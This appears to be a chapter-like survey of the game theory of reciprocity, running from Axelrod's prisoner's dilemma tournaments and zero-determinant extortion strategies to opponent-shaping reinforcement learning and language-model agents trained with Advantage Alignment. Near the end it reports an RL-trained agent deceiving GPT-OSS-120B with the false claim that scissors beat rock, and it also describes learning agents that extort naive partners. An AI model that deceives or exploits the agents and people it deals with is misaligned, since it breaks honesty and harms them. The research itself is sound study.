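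A larger difficulty is that observers may disagree, whereas the standard analysis assumes that they all share the same opinion of each player. If observers form opinions privately and sometimes err, one may think a refusal justified while another thinks it unprovoked. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) reports that simple standing can still sustain cooperation under these conditions but stern judging cannot. The table suggests why. Under simple standing, helping gives the donor a good reputation with every observer who sees the act correctly, whatever they think of the recipient, so those observers can disagree only about refusals. Under stern judging, observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about anyone who helps or refuses that recipient, and the disagreement then spreads to the next player who deals with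 that donor.

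## Computer tournaments and evolving populations

Whether an agent benefits from a concession depends on how its partners respond, which theory does not settle. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this by inviting other people to submit programs to a tournament, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). Game theorists from five disciplines submitted fourteen programs. Each played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against every other program, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, which cooperated half the time. Two programs would get 600 points each if they always cooperated with each other and 200 each if they never did. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points.

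Axelrod circulated these results with an analysis and invited new entries. The second tournament, reported in Axelrod's *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), drew 62 programs from entrants who all had the analysis. This time nobody knew when a match would end. The announced chance of stopping was 0.00346 per round, which puts δ far above the thresholds that tit-for-tat needs. (In practice each pair played five matches, averaging 151 rounds.) The rules let anyone submit anyone else's program, but only Rapoport entered tit-for-tat, and it won again.

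### Winning without beating anyone

Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its partner in a match. It defects only in the round after its partner defects, so it ends the match with as many defections as its partner, or one fewer if the partner defected in the last round. Both players score the same in rounds where they make the same move, and a player who defects alone scores 5 points more than the other. The match therefore ends in a tie or with tit-for-tat 5 points behind.

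Axelrod (1984) prints one such match in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. The opponent, JOSS, played tit-for-tat, except that 10 per cent of the time it defected after its partner had cooperated. Its first unprovoked defection, in round 6, set off a series of alternating retaliations. Another in round 25 led to mutual defection for the rest of the match. JOSS won by 241 to 236, but steady cooperation would have given each player 600 points.

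Axelrod ranked programs by points, not matches won, so 241 was a poor result for JOSS. Other exploiters also scored poorly. The top eight programs in the first tournament were all "nice", Axelrod's word for never defecting first (he disregarded defections in the last few rounds). They averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the others got 401. In the second tournament, fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen.

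Some programs in the second tournament were designed to exploit nice opponents. TESTER defected in the first round to check whether its partner would retaliate. If the partner did, TESTER cooperated and then played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it soon began defecting in every other round. Against TIT FOR TWO TATS, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, TESTER got about 4 points a round and its opponent got 1.5. TRANQUILIZER cooperated for a dozen rounds or more before it began defecting occasionally. But TESTER came 46th and TRANQUILIZER 27th, because other programs retaliated. Both lowered their victims' scores by more than they raised their own. TIT FOR TWO TATS would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it came 24th in the second.

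In the first tournament, DOWNING was the entry closest to a long-run maximiser. It estimated how often its partner cooperated after DOWNING cooperated and after it defected, then chose the moves that would maximise its score over the rest of the match. Both estimates started at one half, which implied that the partner's moves did not depend on DOWNING's. DOWNING therefore always defected in the first two rounds, provoked retaliation and finished tenth. Axelrod calculated that it would have scored 542 points and won with more optimistic starting estimates. Two people entered this revised version in the second tournament, where it finished in the bottom half. TESTER cooperated just over half the time after the revised program cooperated, and the program calculated that it should keep cooperating.

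### How much depended on the field

The results for TIT FOR TWO TATS show that a program's rank depends heavily on which other programs enter. To check whether tit-for-tat's victory also depended on them, Axelrod recalculated the second tournament six times, each time giving one type of opponent five times its actual weight. Tit-for-tat won five of the six. In the other, it came second to a program that had finished 49th in the real tournament. That program cooperated at first, then tested how much it could defect without being punished.

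Axelrod also simulated a long series of tournaments in which high-scoring programs became more common. Each program's share of the next generation was proportional to its present share multiplied by its average score, which is a simple form of *replicator dynamics*. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about 200 generations. By then the programs it exploited were dying out, and by generation 1,000 HARRINGTON had died out too. Tit-for-tat was then the most common program and was still growing fastest.

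That simulation began with plenty of cooperative programs. A lone tit-for-tat player among permanent defectors would die out, because none of them returns its opening concession. But a small group can survive if its members meet each other more often than they would by chance. At δ = 0.9, they do better than the defectors once about 5 per cent of their matches are with one another.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code running and repeated the tournament 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit-for-tat averaged 2.88 points a round and won 63 per cent of the repeats. Most of the rest went to a program by Otto Borufsen that had originally come third. It plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of a run of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether its partner is worth cooperating with. HARRINGTON won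 about 2 per cent. Tit-for-tat was the most likely winner in 1980, but another set of random numbers could easily have produced a different winner.

The field also suited tit-for-tat. Programs cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds on average, and many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won before and wrote programs that would cooperate with it. Knight and colleagues added strategies from a modern library to the field. Tit-for-tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of the tournaments when they added up to four, but it fell out of the top sixteen when they added all 209. Strategies that researchers had trained by automated search took eleven of those sixteen places. The leaders cooperated with each other and exploited weaker programs, as HARRINGTON had tried to do with less success.

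Errors did more harm than a few extra entrants. When Knight and colleagues randomly flipped 1 per cent of moves in the original field, cooperation fell to 65 per cent and tit-for-tat dropped below tenth place. The new winner cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds, compared with 70 per cent for tit-for-tat. The test is slightly unfair, since the contestants would probably have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned errors. But the result agrees with the theory, in which one mistake between two tit-for-tat players can cause a long series of retaliations.

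### Enforcing an unequal split

In a long match, tit-for-tat keeps the two players' average scores level whatever its partner does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that tit-for-tat belongs to a large family of strategies that enforce a fixed relationship between the two scores, and that this relationship can favor one player.

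Two players, X and Y, earn average payoffs per round of s_X and s_Y. X looks only at the last round and has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome: CC, CD, DC and DD, with X's move first. Over a long match, X must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, to within one switch. Because the four probabilities determine how often X switches after each outcome, this balance gives an equation for how often the four outcomes occur, and it holds whatever strategy Y uses. X can choose the probabilities so that this becomes an equation about the average payoffs.

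For X to gain three times as much as Y over the mutual-defection payoff of 1, s_X − 1 must equal 3(s_Y − 1). After each outcome, X subtracts 1 from both players' payoffs, subtracts three times Y's result from its own, and divides by 26. If the final number is negative, its size is the probability that X switches from cooperation to defection. If it is positive, it is the probability that X switches from defection to cooperation.

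| Last round | X's payoff | Y's payoff | (X's payoff − 1) − 3(Y's payoff − 1) | Probability that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If CC, CD and DC now stand for the shares of rounds with those outcomes, the balance of switches is 4CC + 13CD = 7DC. Moving everything to one side gives −4CC − 13CD + 7DC = 0, which means that the fourth column averages zero over the match. But the average of that column is also (s_X − 1) − 3(s_Y − 1). X has therefore enforced the relation without knowing anything about Y. (Any divisor from 13 upwards would do. A larger one only makes X slower to switch.)

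Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a proof along these lines. Press and Dyson's own proof has X choose its probabilities so that a certain determinant equals zero, which is why they call these *zero-determinant strategies*. The extortionate ones enforce

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

where the extortion factor χ is greater than 1. Tit-for-tat is the fair case, χ = 1. Other members of the family let X fix Y's score at any value from P to R, although no strategy lets X fix its own. The derivation assumes an endless match. In matches that may stop, Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, found that the strategies exist only above a threshold value of δ, which is 1/2 here for those that fix the partner's score.

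### Why the partner gives in

If Y cooperates in every round, only CC and DC can occur, and 4CC = 7DC, so CC makes up 7/11 of the rounds and DC 4/11. X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and Y averages 21/11, or about 1.91. If Y defects in every round, X soon defects permanently too, and both get 1.

Y can score at most 21/11. It always gets a quarter of the combined gain over mutual defection, so it can raise its own score only by raising the total, which is highest when Y cooperates throughout. Y's cooperation is therefore a case of submission. A partner that keeps adjusting its behaviour towards higher payoffs will tend to end up cooperating throughout, giving X three points for each one it gains. Press and Dyson simulated ten such learning processes against an extortioner with χ = 5, and all ten ended with about 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the partner. They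 did not prove that every path of small improvements leads to this result, but they did prove that Y cannot escape the extortion by having a longer memory.

As χ rises, Y's reward for full cooperation falls towards 1, which is what it gets by defecting anyway. Y therefore has less to gain by cooperating, which limits greed to some extent.

Y's surrender also depends on X never changing its strategy. If X is watching and willing to adjust, Y can refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' scores, until X settles for a smaller share. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing achieves nothing if X has fixed its strategy and is no longer watching.

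Tit-for-tat automatically resists extortion because it keeps the two players' scores equal, and the only equal scores that satisfy the extortioner's equation, s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1), are 1 and 1. Two extortioners also end up with 1 each. The second enforces s_Y − 1 = 3(s_X − 1), and together the equations require s_X − 1 to equal nine times itself, so both players' gains above 1 must be zero. Neither extortioner ever cooperates after a round of mutual defection, so the first such round permanently ends cooperation between them.

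### Generous strategies

Replacing P with R in the formula gives

s_X − R = χ(s_Y − R).

The players now share the shortfall from mutual cooperation, and X bears the larger part of it. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call strategies of this form *generous*. With χ = 2, for example, X can cooperate with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 after CC, CD, DC and DD. Against this strategy, a partner that always defects averages 1.89, while X averages 0.78. The partner would get 3 by cooperating, so a selfish partner still has good reason to cooperate.

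The next table compares the two zero-determinant strategies with permanent defection and permanent cooperation. Each number is the long-run average for the player named on the left.

| | Against extortioner (χ = 3) | Against generous player (χ = 2) | Against permanent defector | Against permanent cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 2.2 | 1 | 3.73 |
| **Generous player** | 1.4 | 3 | 0.78 | 3 |
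| **Permanent defector** | 1 | 1.89 | 1 | 5 |
| **Permanent cooperator** | 1.91 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When an extortioner meets a generous player, the extortioner scores 2.2 and the generous player 1.4. Yet a player scores more by being generous against either strategy, getting 1.4 instead of 1 against an extortioner and 3 instead of 2.2 against a generous player. In a large population of these two strategies, the generous players therefore score higher on average whatever the proportions.

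Results differ in very small populations because no player plays against itself. With one player of each kind, the extortioner plays only the generous player and earns more. With one extortioner and two generous players, all three average 2.2. With five or more players, the generous ones earn more in every possible mixture.

### Extortion and generosity in evolving populations

Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players copied one another and were more likely to copy those with higher payoffs. Occasional random changes brought in other strategies. In reasonably large populations, extortion was never the most common strategy, but it helped cooperation get started.

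The payoffs above show how this can happen. Win-stay, lose-shift struggles to enter a population of permanent defectors, since it gets 0.5 a round from a defector while defectors get 1 from each other. But extortioners and defectors both get 1 whichever of the two they meet, so extortion can become common by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift can then take over, because it gets about 1.45 from an extortioner with χ = 3, while extortioners get only 1 from each other. This difference arises because win-stay, lose-shift tries cooperating again after mutual defection, and an extortioner never does. Hilbe and colleagues therefore describe extortion as a catalyst, a role that tit-for-tat can also play.

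They then allowed any strategy that depends only on the last round. With their settings, selection favoured extortion only in very small populations, up to about ten players. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) reached a similar conclusion. They also considered extortioners that recognise and spare their own kind. This removes the main weakness of extortion, but they expected the advantage to be short-lived because opponents would evolve ways to evade recognition.

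Extortion can last when extortioners never play each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated a population of hosts and a population of the symbionts that live in them, and matched hosts only with symbionts. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first, but the slower hosts later extorted them and, in one set of simulations, took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. This happens because the side that adapts quickly keeps finding its best reply, which against an extortioner is to give in.

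Stewart and Plotkin applied the same kind of copying process to generous strategies. They call a strategy *robust* if a single newcomer playing any rival strategy takes over a population of *N* players with probability no higher than 1/*N*, the chance it would have if payoffs made no difference. When selection is weak, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust if χ is at most (2*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1). (Their χ is the inverse of the one used here, so their formula is inverted too.) The limit is 1 for two players, which rules out any generosity. It rises to 1.5 for five players and 1.97 for a hundred, and approaches 2 without reaching it as the population grows, so the generous strategy in the table is slightly too generous to be robust.

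The simulations were consistent with this. Populations of 100 that started with extortion and could adopt any zero-determinant strategy moved to generosity. When players could adopt any strategy based on the last round, larger populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than expected by chance. In very small populations, extortion was common and generosity almost absent. Hilbe and colleagues had found that selection does not favour zero-determinant strategies as a whole, but that average includes generous strategies that do succeed.

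Generosity did well in a tournament too. Knight and colleagues combined the entries in Axelrod's second tournament with the strategies from an earlier contest by Stewart and Plotkin, and a generous zero-determinant strategy came first with 2.83 points a round. Tit-for-tat was close behind in fourth with 2.81, and most of the entries still came from Axelrod's tournament.

### What the modeller decides

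The choice of which strategies to include can determine the result of a tournament or evolutionary simulation. Stewart and Plotkin found that either win-stay, lose-shift or a generous strategy could do best, depending on the population size, the rate of random change and which strategies were available. Results for exploitative strategies also vary. HARRINGTON died out because the strategies it exploited died out. In the tournament with 272 strategies, weak programs stayed in the field however badly they scored, and the leaders benefited from playing them. Exploitation can therefore keep succeeding where there is a continuing supply of naive partners, and anyone designing a simulation has to assume whether there is one.

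The copying rule matters at least as much. In all these evolutionary models, strategies spread by earning a high average payoff. If the lower scorer instead copied the higher scorer after each match, extortioners would spread among generous players, because they win every such meeting by 2.2 to 1.4. Tit-for-tat could never spread this way, because it never wins a match. Researchers can simulate the consequences of either rule, but to find out which one applies to a given group of agents, they have to observe those agents or the people who choose between them.

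## Learning agents that seek only their own reward

Many AI agents learn their behaviour through *reinforcement learning*, unlike the programs in Axelrod's tournaments, which entrants wrote in advance, and the players in the evolutionary models, which copied one another. These agents try actions, receive numerical rewards, and gradually shift towards the actions that brought higher rewards. An agent rewarded only for its own points can still learn to concede, but this depends largely on how its learning rule treats the other players.

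### Why naive learners end up defecting

An agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that remembers only the last round needs five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that set the two agents' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected total reward over a match. A *naive learner* finds the small change in θ₁ that would raise V₁ fastest if θ₂ stayed the same, makes it, and repeats the process after the next batch of matches. Its partner does the same with θ₂ and V₂.

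In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) used a prisoner's dilemma with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3 to train 50 pairs of learners that each sought only their own reward. The learners averaged −1.98 points a round, which is almost complete mutual defection. They were patient enough to cooperate, since they valued the next round at 0.96 of the present one. With these payoffs, grim trigger and tit-for-tat can each sustain cooperation when that value is only 0.5.

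V₁ covers the later rounds of a match but not the later stages of training. Agent 1's moves affect which of agent 2's actions earn high reward, and therefore what agent 2 learns. A naive learner does not account for this effect because it treats θ₂ as fixed.

The donation game shows the omission in miniature. Let helping cost 1 and bring the recipient 3. The agent helps with probability *p* if its partner helped in the last round and *q* if it refused, and the partner helps with probability *y* regardless. Over a long match the average payoffs per round are:

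- Agent: 3*y* − [*py* + *q*(1 − *y*)]
- Partner: 3[*py* + *q*(1 − *y*)] − *y*

With *y* fixed, raising *p* or *q* only lowers the agent's payoff, so a naive agent reduces both. The partner's payoff changes by 3(*p* − *q*) − 1 for each unit of *y*, so the partner learns to help more often if *p* − *q* is above 1/3 and less often if it is below. The agent would benefit from widening the gap between *p* and *q*, but its learning rule leaves out this benefit. If all three probabilities start at one half and both players learn at the same speed, both stop helping.

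There are exceptions. A Q-learner continually updates its estimate of each action's value in each situation. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that a Q-learner playing against itself can learn the strategy win-stay, lose-shift. In the last phase of the proof, both sides make the same move in every round, so the learner compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, as a player facing its exact copy would. In the paper's simulations, breaking any one of three assumptions prevented this outcome.

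The second exception requires a population of learners. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies selfish learners that respond only to their partner's last move and adjust their strategies to earn more against the whole population. When they all learn at the same rate, they end up defecting unconditionally. When their learning rates vary, they settle on a range of generous tit-for-tat strategies and earn nearly the highest payoffs possible. Randomness in learning can have a similar effect in a population, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ends up defecting against each other.

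### LOLA: learning about the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues proposed a different objective, which they called *learning with opponent-learning awareness*, or LOLA. Agent 1 still cares only about its own reward, but it maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ₁)),

where Δθ₂ is the change that agent 2 would make in one naive learning step. The change depends on θ₁ because agent 2 learns from playing against agent 1. If η is the size of agent 2's step, the direction in which agent 1 adjusts its policy is approximately

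∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the one a naive learner uses. The second multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy by how much agent 1 can produce that change through its effect on agent 2's incentives.

In the donation example, raising *y* benefits the agent at a rate of 3 − (*p* − *q*), which is 3 at the starting point. Raising *p* makes helping more profitable for the partner at a rate of 3, and raising *q* makes it less profitable at the same rate. The extra term is therefore 9η for *p* and −9η for *q*, while the naive term is −1/2 for each. If η is above 1/18, the agent learns tit-for-tat, helping a partner that has just helped and refusing one that has just refused, even though it has no concern for the partner.

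LOLA pairs learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. They played it with a probability of 81 per cent and earned an average reward of −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of full cooperation. When the agents had to estimate the mathematical terms from sampled play, these figures were 66 per cent and −1.17. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on unexpected results in AI research, the rediscovery surprised the researchers.

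Foerster and colleagues also paired different kinds of learners with each other. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its partner uses ordinary LOLA and tries to exploit that. Each number is the average payoff of the learner named on the left.

| | Against naive learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |

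LOLA earns more than naive learning whether the partner uses naive learning, LOLA or second-order LOLA. The second-order agent tried to exploit LOLA but earned −1.17 against it, less than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA would have earned. This is limited evidence of robustness, since the second-order agent also learned by small local steps. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

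They then tried the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid. Picking up any coin earns a point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points, so leaving it alone is a concession. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour and averaged about zero points. When LOLA agents could read the other agent's parameters directly, about 80 per cent of the coins they took were their own colour, compared with about 60 per cent when they had to infer the parameters from the other agent's moves.

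### What later work corrected

LOLA assumes that its partner will take a naive learning step, which is false when the partner also uses LOLA. In the tandem game from *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), two riders facing opposite directions on a tandem choose how hard to pedal. Each LOLA agent pedals harder to make the other give way, and both end up worse off. More generally, LOLA can move agents away from points where neither would otherwise have a reason to change. The paper's remedy restores a term that Foerster and colleagues had dropped from the calculation.

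*COLA* (2022) instead looks for a pair of learning rules that correctly predict each other. This removes the false assumption, but contrary to what researchers had believed, it does not guarantee that the agents will settle at the game's stable points.

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found a more practical weakness in LOLA, which may update two neural networks very differently even when they behave identically, because their weights differ. Agents that learned tit-for-tat when their policy was a simple table of probabilities often learned to defect when it was a neural network. Zhao and colleagues' version, POLA, penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in weights. In a game where the agents could use the entire history of play, POLA pairs almost always cooperated, whereas LOLA pairs often defected. The POLA agents also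 defected against a program that always defected, so they did not cooperate unconditionally. POLA worked about as well in this game when agents had to infer their partner's policy, but each update usually needs many simulated matches.

Another method, M-FOS, does not need an explicit model of how the partner learns. It treats the partner's training as a longer game in which each move is a policy for an entire match and the reward is the agent's total reward from that match. The agent can then learn by trial and error which policies lead the partner to learn behavior that benefits the agent.

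### Extortion on both sides

These methods show that learning-aware agents can cooperate, but not why two agents would cooperate when each is trying to steer the other. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explained this with a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1.

A learning-aware agent trained only against naive learners learned to extort them, even if it started by always defecting. Its policy closely resembled the extortionate strategies of Press and Dyson, and the naive learners gave in, as adaptive partners had in Press and Dyson's simulations.

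Meulemans and colleagues then trained two such extortioners against each other, and both became cooperative. Two extortioners with fixed strategies necessarily end in permanent mutual defection. But an extortionate policy rewards its partner for cooperating more, and a learning agent responds to that incentive. Each agent therefore pushes the other towards cooperation, and neither has a compliant partner to exploit.

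The process needs naive learners to start. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because none of them could discover, by watching a partner learn, that its own moves affected the outcome. In a mixed group, naive partners gave agents an incentive to move from defection to extortion, and learning-aware partners gave them an incentive to move from extortion to cooperation.

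Mutual defection is not an equilibrium in the mixed group. An agent that always defects can increase its reward by sometimes cooperating after defecting on a cooperator. This rewards naive partners for trying cooperation, so they try it more often. Strict tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either, because an agent can teach naive learners faster with a slightly different policy. Agents that began with tit-for-tat moved away from it but still cooperated fully with one another.

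The same account explains LOLA's success and one of its failures. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the partner's actual policy. When LOLA looks only a step or two ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the real partner, which is itself trying to extort, so both incentives are present. After 20 steps, the simulated learner has moved far from the real partner, and only the incentive to extort remains. LOLA agents that looked 20 steps ahead earned little from each other. Their policies could still extort a new naive learner, so the low earnings were not caused by always defecting. Adding an ordinary learning step against the real partner improved their results.

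Meulemans and colleagues also developed COALA-PG, a learning rule for agents that have no access to their partners' parameters. Suppose a naive partner plays 16 matches in parallel before updating its policy. Each match contributes only a sixteenth of that update, but the update changes the partner's behaviour in all 16 matches that follow. COALA-PG credits a move in one match with its effect on all 16 later ones. M-FOS gives too much weight to the reward from the current match, which obscures this effect.

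The difference determined the outcome when neural networks played series of 20 ten-round matches and three-quarters of their training partners were naive learners. Agents trained with COALA-PG extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, while the same networks trained with M-FOS defected. The COALA-PG agents had to work out which kind of partner they faced from its play. When trained only against naive learners, they encouraged cooperation early in the series and exploited it towards the end.

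The last test was CleanUp-lite, a game on a grid of 20 squares. Agents earn points by picking apples, which grow more slowly as a river becomes polluted. Cleaning the river earns nothing for the agent that does it, and either agent can freeze the other for five steps. COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly, froze each other less often and earned more than agents trained by the earlier methods. Naive learners did most of the cleaning when paired with a COALA-PG agent, yet earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. An agent can therefore earn more with a partner that takes an unfair share than with one that cannot maintain cooperation.

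### Adapting within a single game

In these experiments the designers decided which agents were naive and which were learning-aware. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that one agent can take both roles. Through *in-context learning*, a network that receives the full history of a match can use it to adapt to its partner within that match, while its weights stay the same. Ordinary training changes the weights more slowly, over many matches.

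The matches lasted 100 rounds, with the same payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues used. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

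Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. The first, A2C, is a standard algorithm that treats other agents as part of the environment, which makes it a naive learner by the definition above. The second, their own Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict the moves and rewards of a match, uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible move, and shifts the agent towards moves with better simulated results. Learning agents came to cooperate with one another under both methods, across ten runs. Neither method calculates how the partner learns.

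Removing either of two ingredients led to mutual defection:

- **No random strategies.** When the agents trained only against another learning agent, they had no need to learn how to adapt to different partners.
- **Known partners.** When the agents received a fixed partner's probabilities, or a signal that the partner was another learning agent, they had no need to infer this from its moves.

The second result is the more surprising, since extra information about a partner would seem to make cooperation easier. But an agent that knows its partner's policy from the start can choose a reply at once. It does not acquire the habit of adjusting during a match, so its partner has nothing to influence. (The first comparison is less clean for Predictive Policy Improvement, because Weis and colleagues also had to remove the random strategies from the data used to prepare the network.)

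They then studied the steps of this process separately. An agent trained only against random strategies learned to identify its partner and move towards the best reply within a match. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new one learned to extort it. The extortioner earned about 0.9 points a round under Predictive Policy Improvement and about 1.25 under A2C, where full cooperation would bring each player 1. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation during the match, and training then made the change permanent. Training on the mixture of partners combines these pressures, because the random strategies keep the agents adaptable and their adaptability leaves them open to extortion by each other.

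The last step was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, depending on the random seed used in training. The matches also had a fixed last round, which in theory can undo cooperation between selfish players. Weis and colleagues used 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, which they considered adequate for networks as small as theirs. A more capable agent might learn to exploit the last round, and they did not test whether cooperation would survive that.

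### Language models trained for their own reward

Language models begin with habits learned from human writing, and developers train them further to behave well, so they might be less prone to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They trained each model with ordinary reinforcement learning as it played against itself, rewarding each side for its own points.

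The three games each lasted ten rounds. The first was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and its two actions were labelled A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In the second, the players divided hats, books and balls worth different amounts to each player.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, added conversation. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each draws rock, paper or scissors and sees only its own hand. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange one message each, then simultaneously state how many coins they want. If the demands total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. When both players demand all ten, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand instead asks for nothing, it gives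 up 5 points and the other gains 50. Two players who always do this average 50 points each, since each wins half the hands over time.

All the models became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma they started with better results than mutual defection, but lost that advantage as they learned to defect. In Trust-and-Split they learned to report their hands honestly and then demand all the coins.

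Piche and colleagues then used *Advantage Alignment*, an algorithm that earlier researchers had developed for small networks. LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. Advantage Alignment avoids this by assuming instead that the more an action has rewarded the partner, the more often the partner will choose it. An agent can therefore encourage an action by making sure the partner does well after taking it.

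The algorithm works with *advantages*. An agent's advantage in a round, A, is the amount by which its results from that round onwards exceed what it would normally expect. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's action in round *t* in proportion to its own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(*t*) + βγ · A₂(*t*) · [γA₁(*t* − 1) + γ²A₁(*t* − 2) + …],

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ discounts earlier rounds and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum in brackets measures how well agent 1 has done recently. If it is positive, training reinforces actions that benefit the partner. If it is negative, training reinforces actions that harm the partner.

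Suppose an action reduces agent 1's advantage by 1 and gives the partner an advantage of 3, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If agent 1's only earlier advantage was +2 in the previous round, the total is −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 1.8 = 1.43, so the agent learns to make the concession. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −3.43 and it learns to withhold the concession. The agent considers the partner's results only as a way to influence the partner, so it is not prosocial.

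In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen models trained this way averaged 2.96 points a round against themselves. With β set to zero, they averaged 1.0, which means they always defected. The next table gives the results for the other games. The points before the slash belong to the player named first. In the item game, "greedy" players always demand everything, and "cooperators" follow a fixed cooperative rule. In Trust-and-Split, greedy players were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and cooperators were trained on the players' combined reward.

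| Pairing | Item game | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator with greedy | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |

Against a greedy partner, the Advantage Alignment agent does almost as well as a greedy agent would, while a cooperator does much worse. It gains substantially when paired with another agent of the same type. It also takes more than half from cooperators, as expected of a selfish agent whose partner never retaliates.

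Fixed opponents are an easy test, so Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to beat a given opponent in Trust-and-Split. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model run with little reasoning effort, the new agent began to gain an advantage after about 50 training steps. One of its tactics was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A similar attack on GPT-5 nano also worked, in a single run. Against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, however, the new agents gained no advantage and learned to cooperate, in results averaged over eight runs. This is much stronger evidence of robust reciprocity than a good score against tit-for-tat. The comparison with the OpenAI models is weaker evidence, because both are small or lightly reasoning models from 2025 and neither was trained in the game.

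Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced the right behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma but not robust cooperation in the other two games. In the item game, agents became greedy during training unless they played half their matches against earlier versions of themselves. Setting β too high backfired, because agents could increase the added term by doing badly themselves.

Even with the full method, two of the eight runs in each splitting game ended in greedy play, and the averages in the table include these runs. If the failed Trust-and-Split runs scored 27.5, the score for greedy play, the six successful ones averaged about 46 out of 50. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs failed and the model began to produce malformed text.

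### Beyond small games

Most of this evidence comes from two players who trained together. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, an Advantage Alignment agent that "played itself" faced a copy from the same training run. They did not pair agents from separate runs, so it is unknown whether two agents that learned reciprocity separately would recognise it in each other. Companies that train their agents separately would face this problem. Foerster and colleagues came closer to testing this with a tournament in which LOLA met several other learning algorithms and earned the highest average reward in the prisoner's dilemma. However, the agents in that tournament continued to learn during play and had only two actions.

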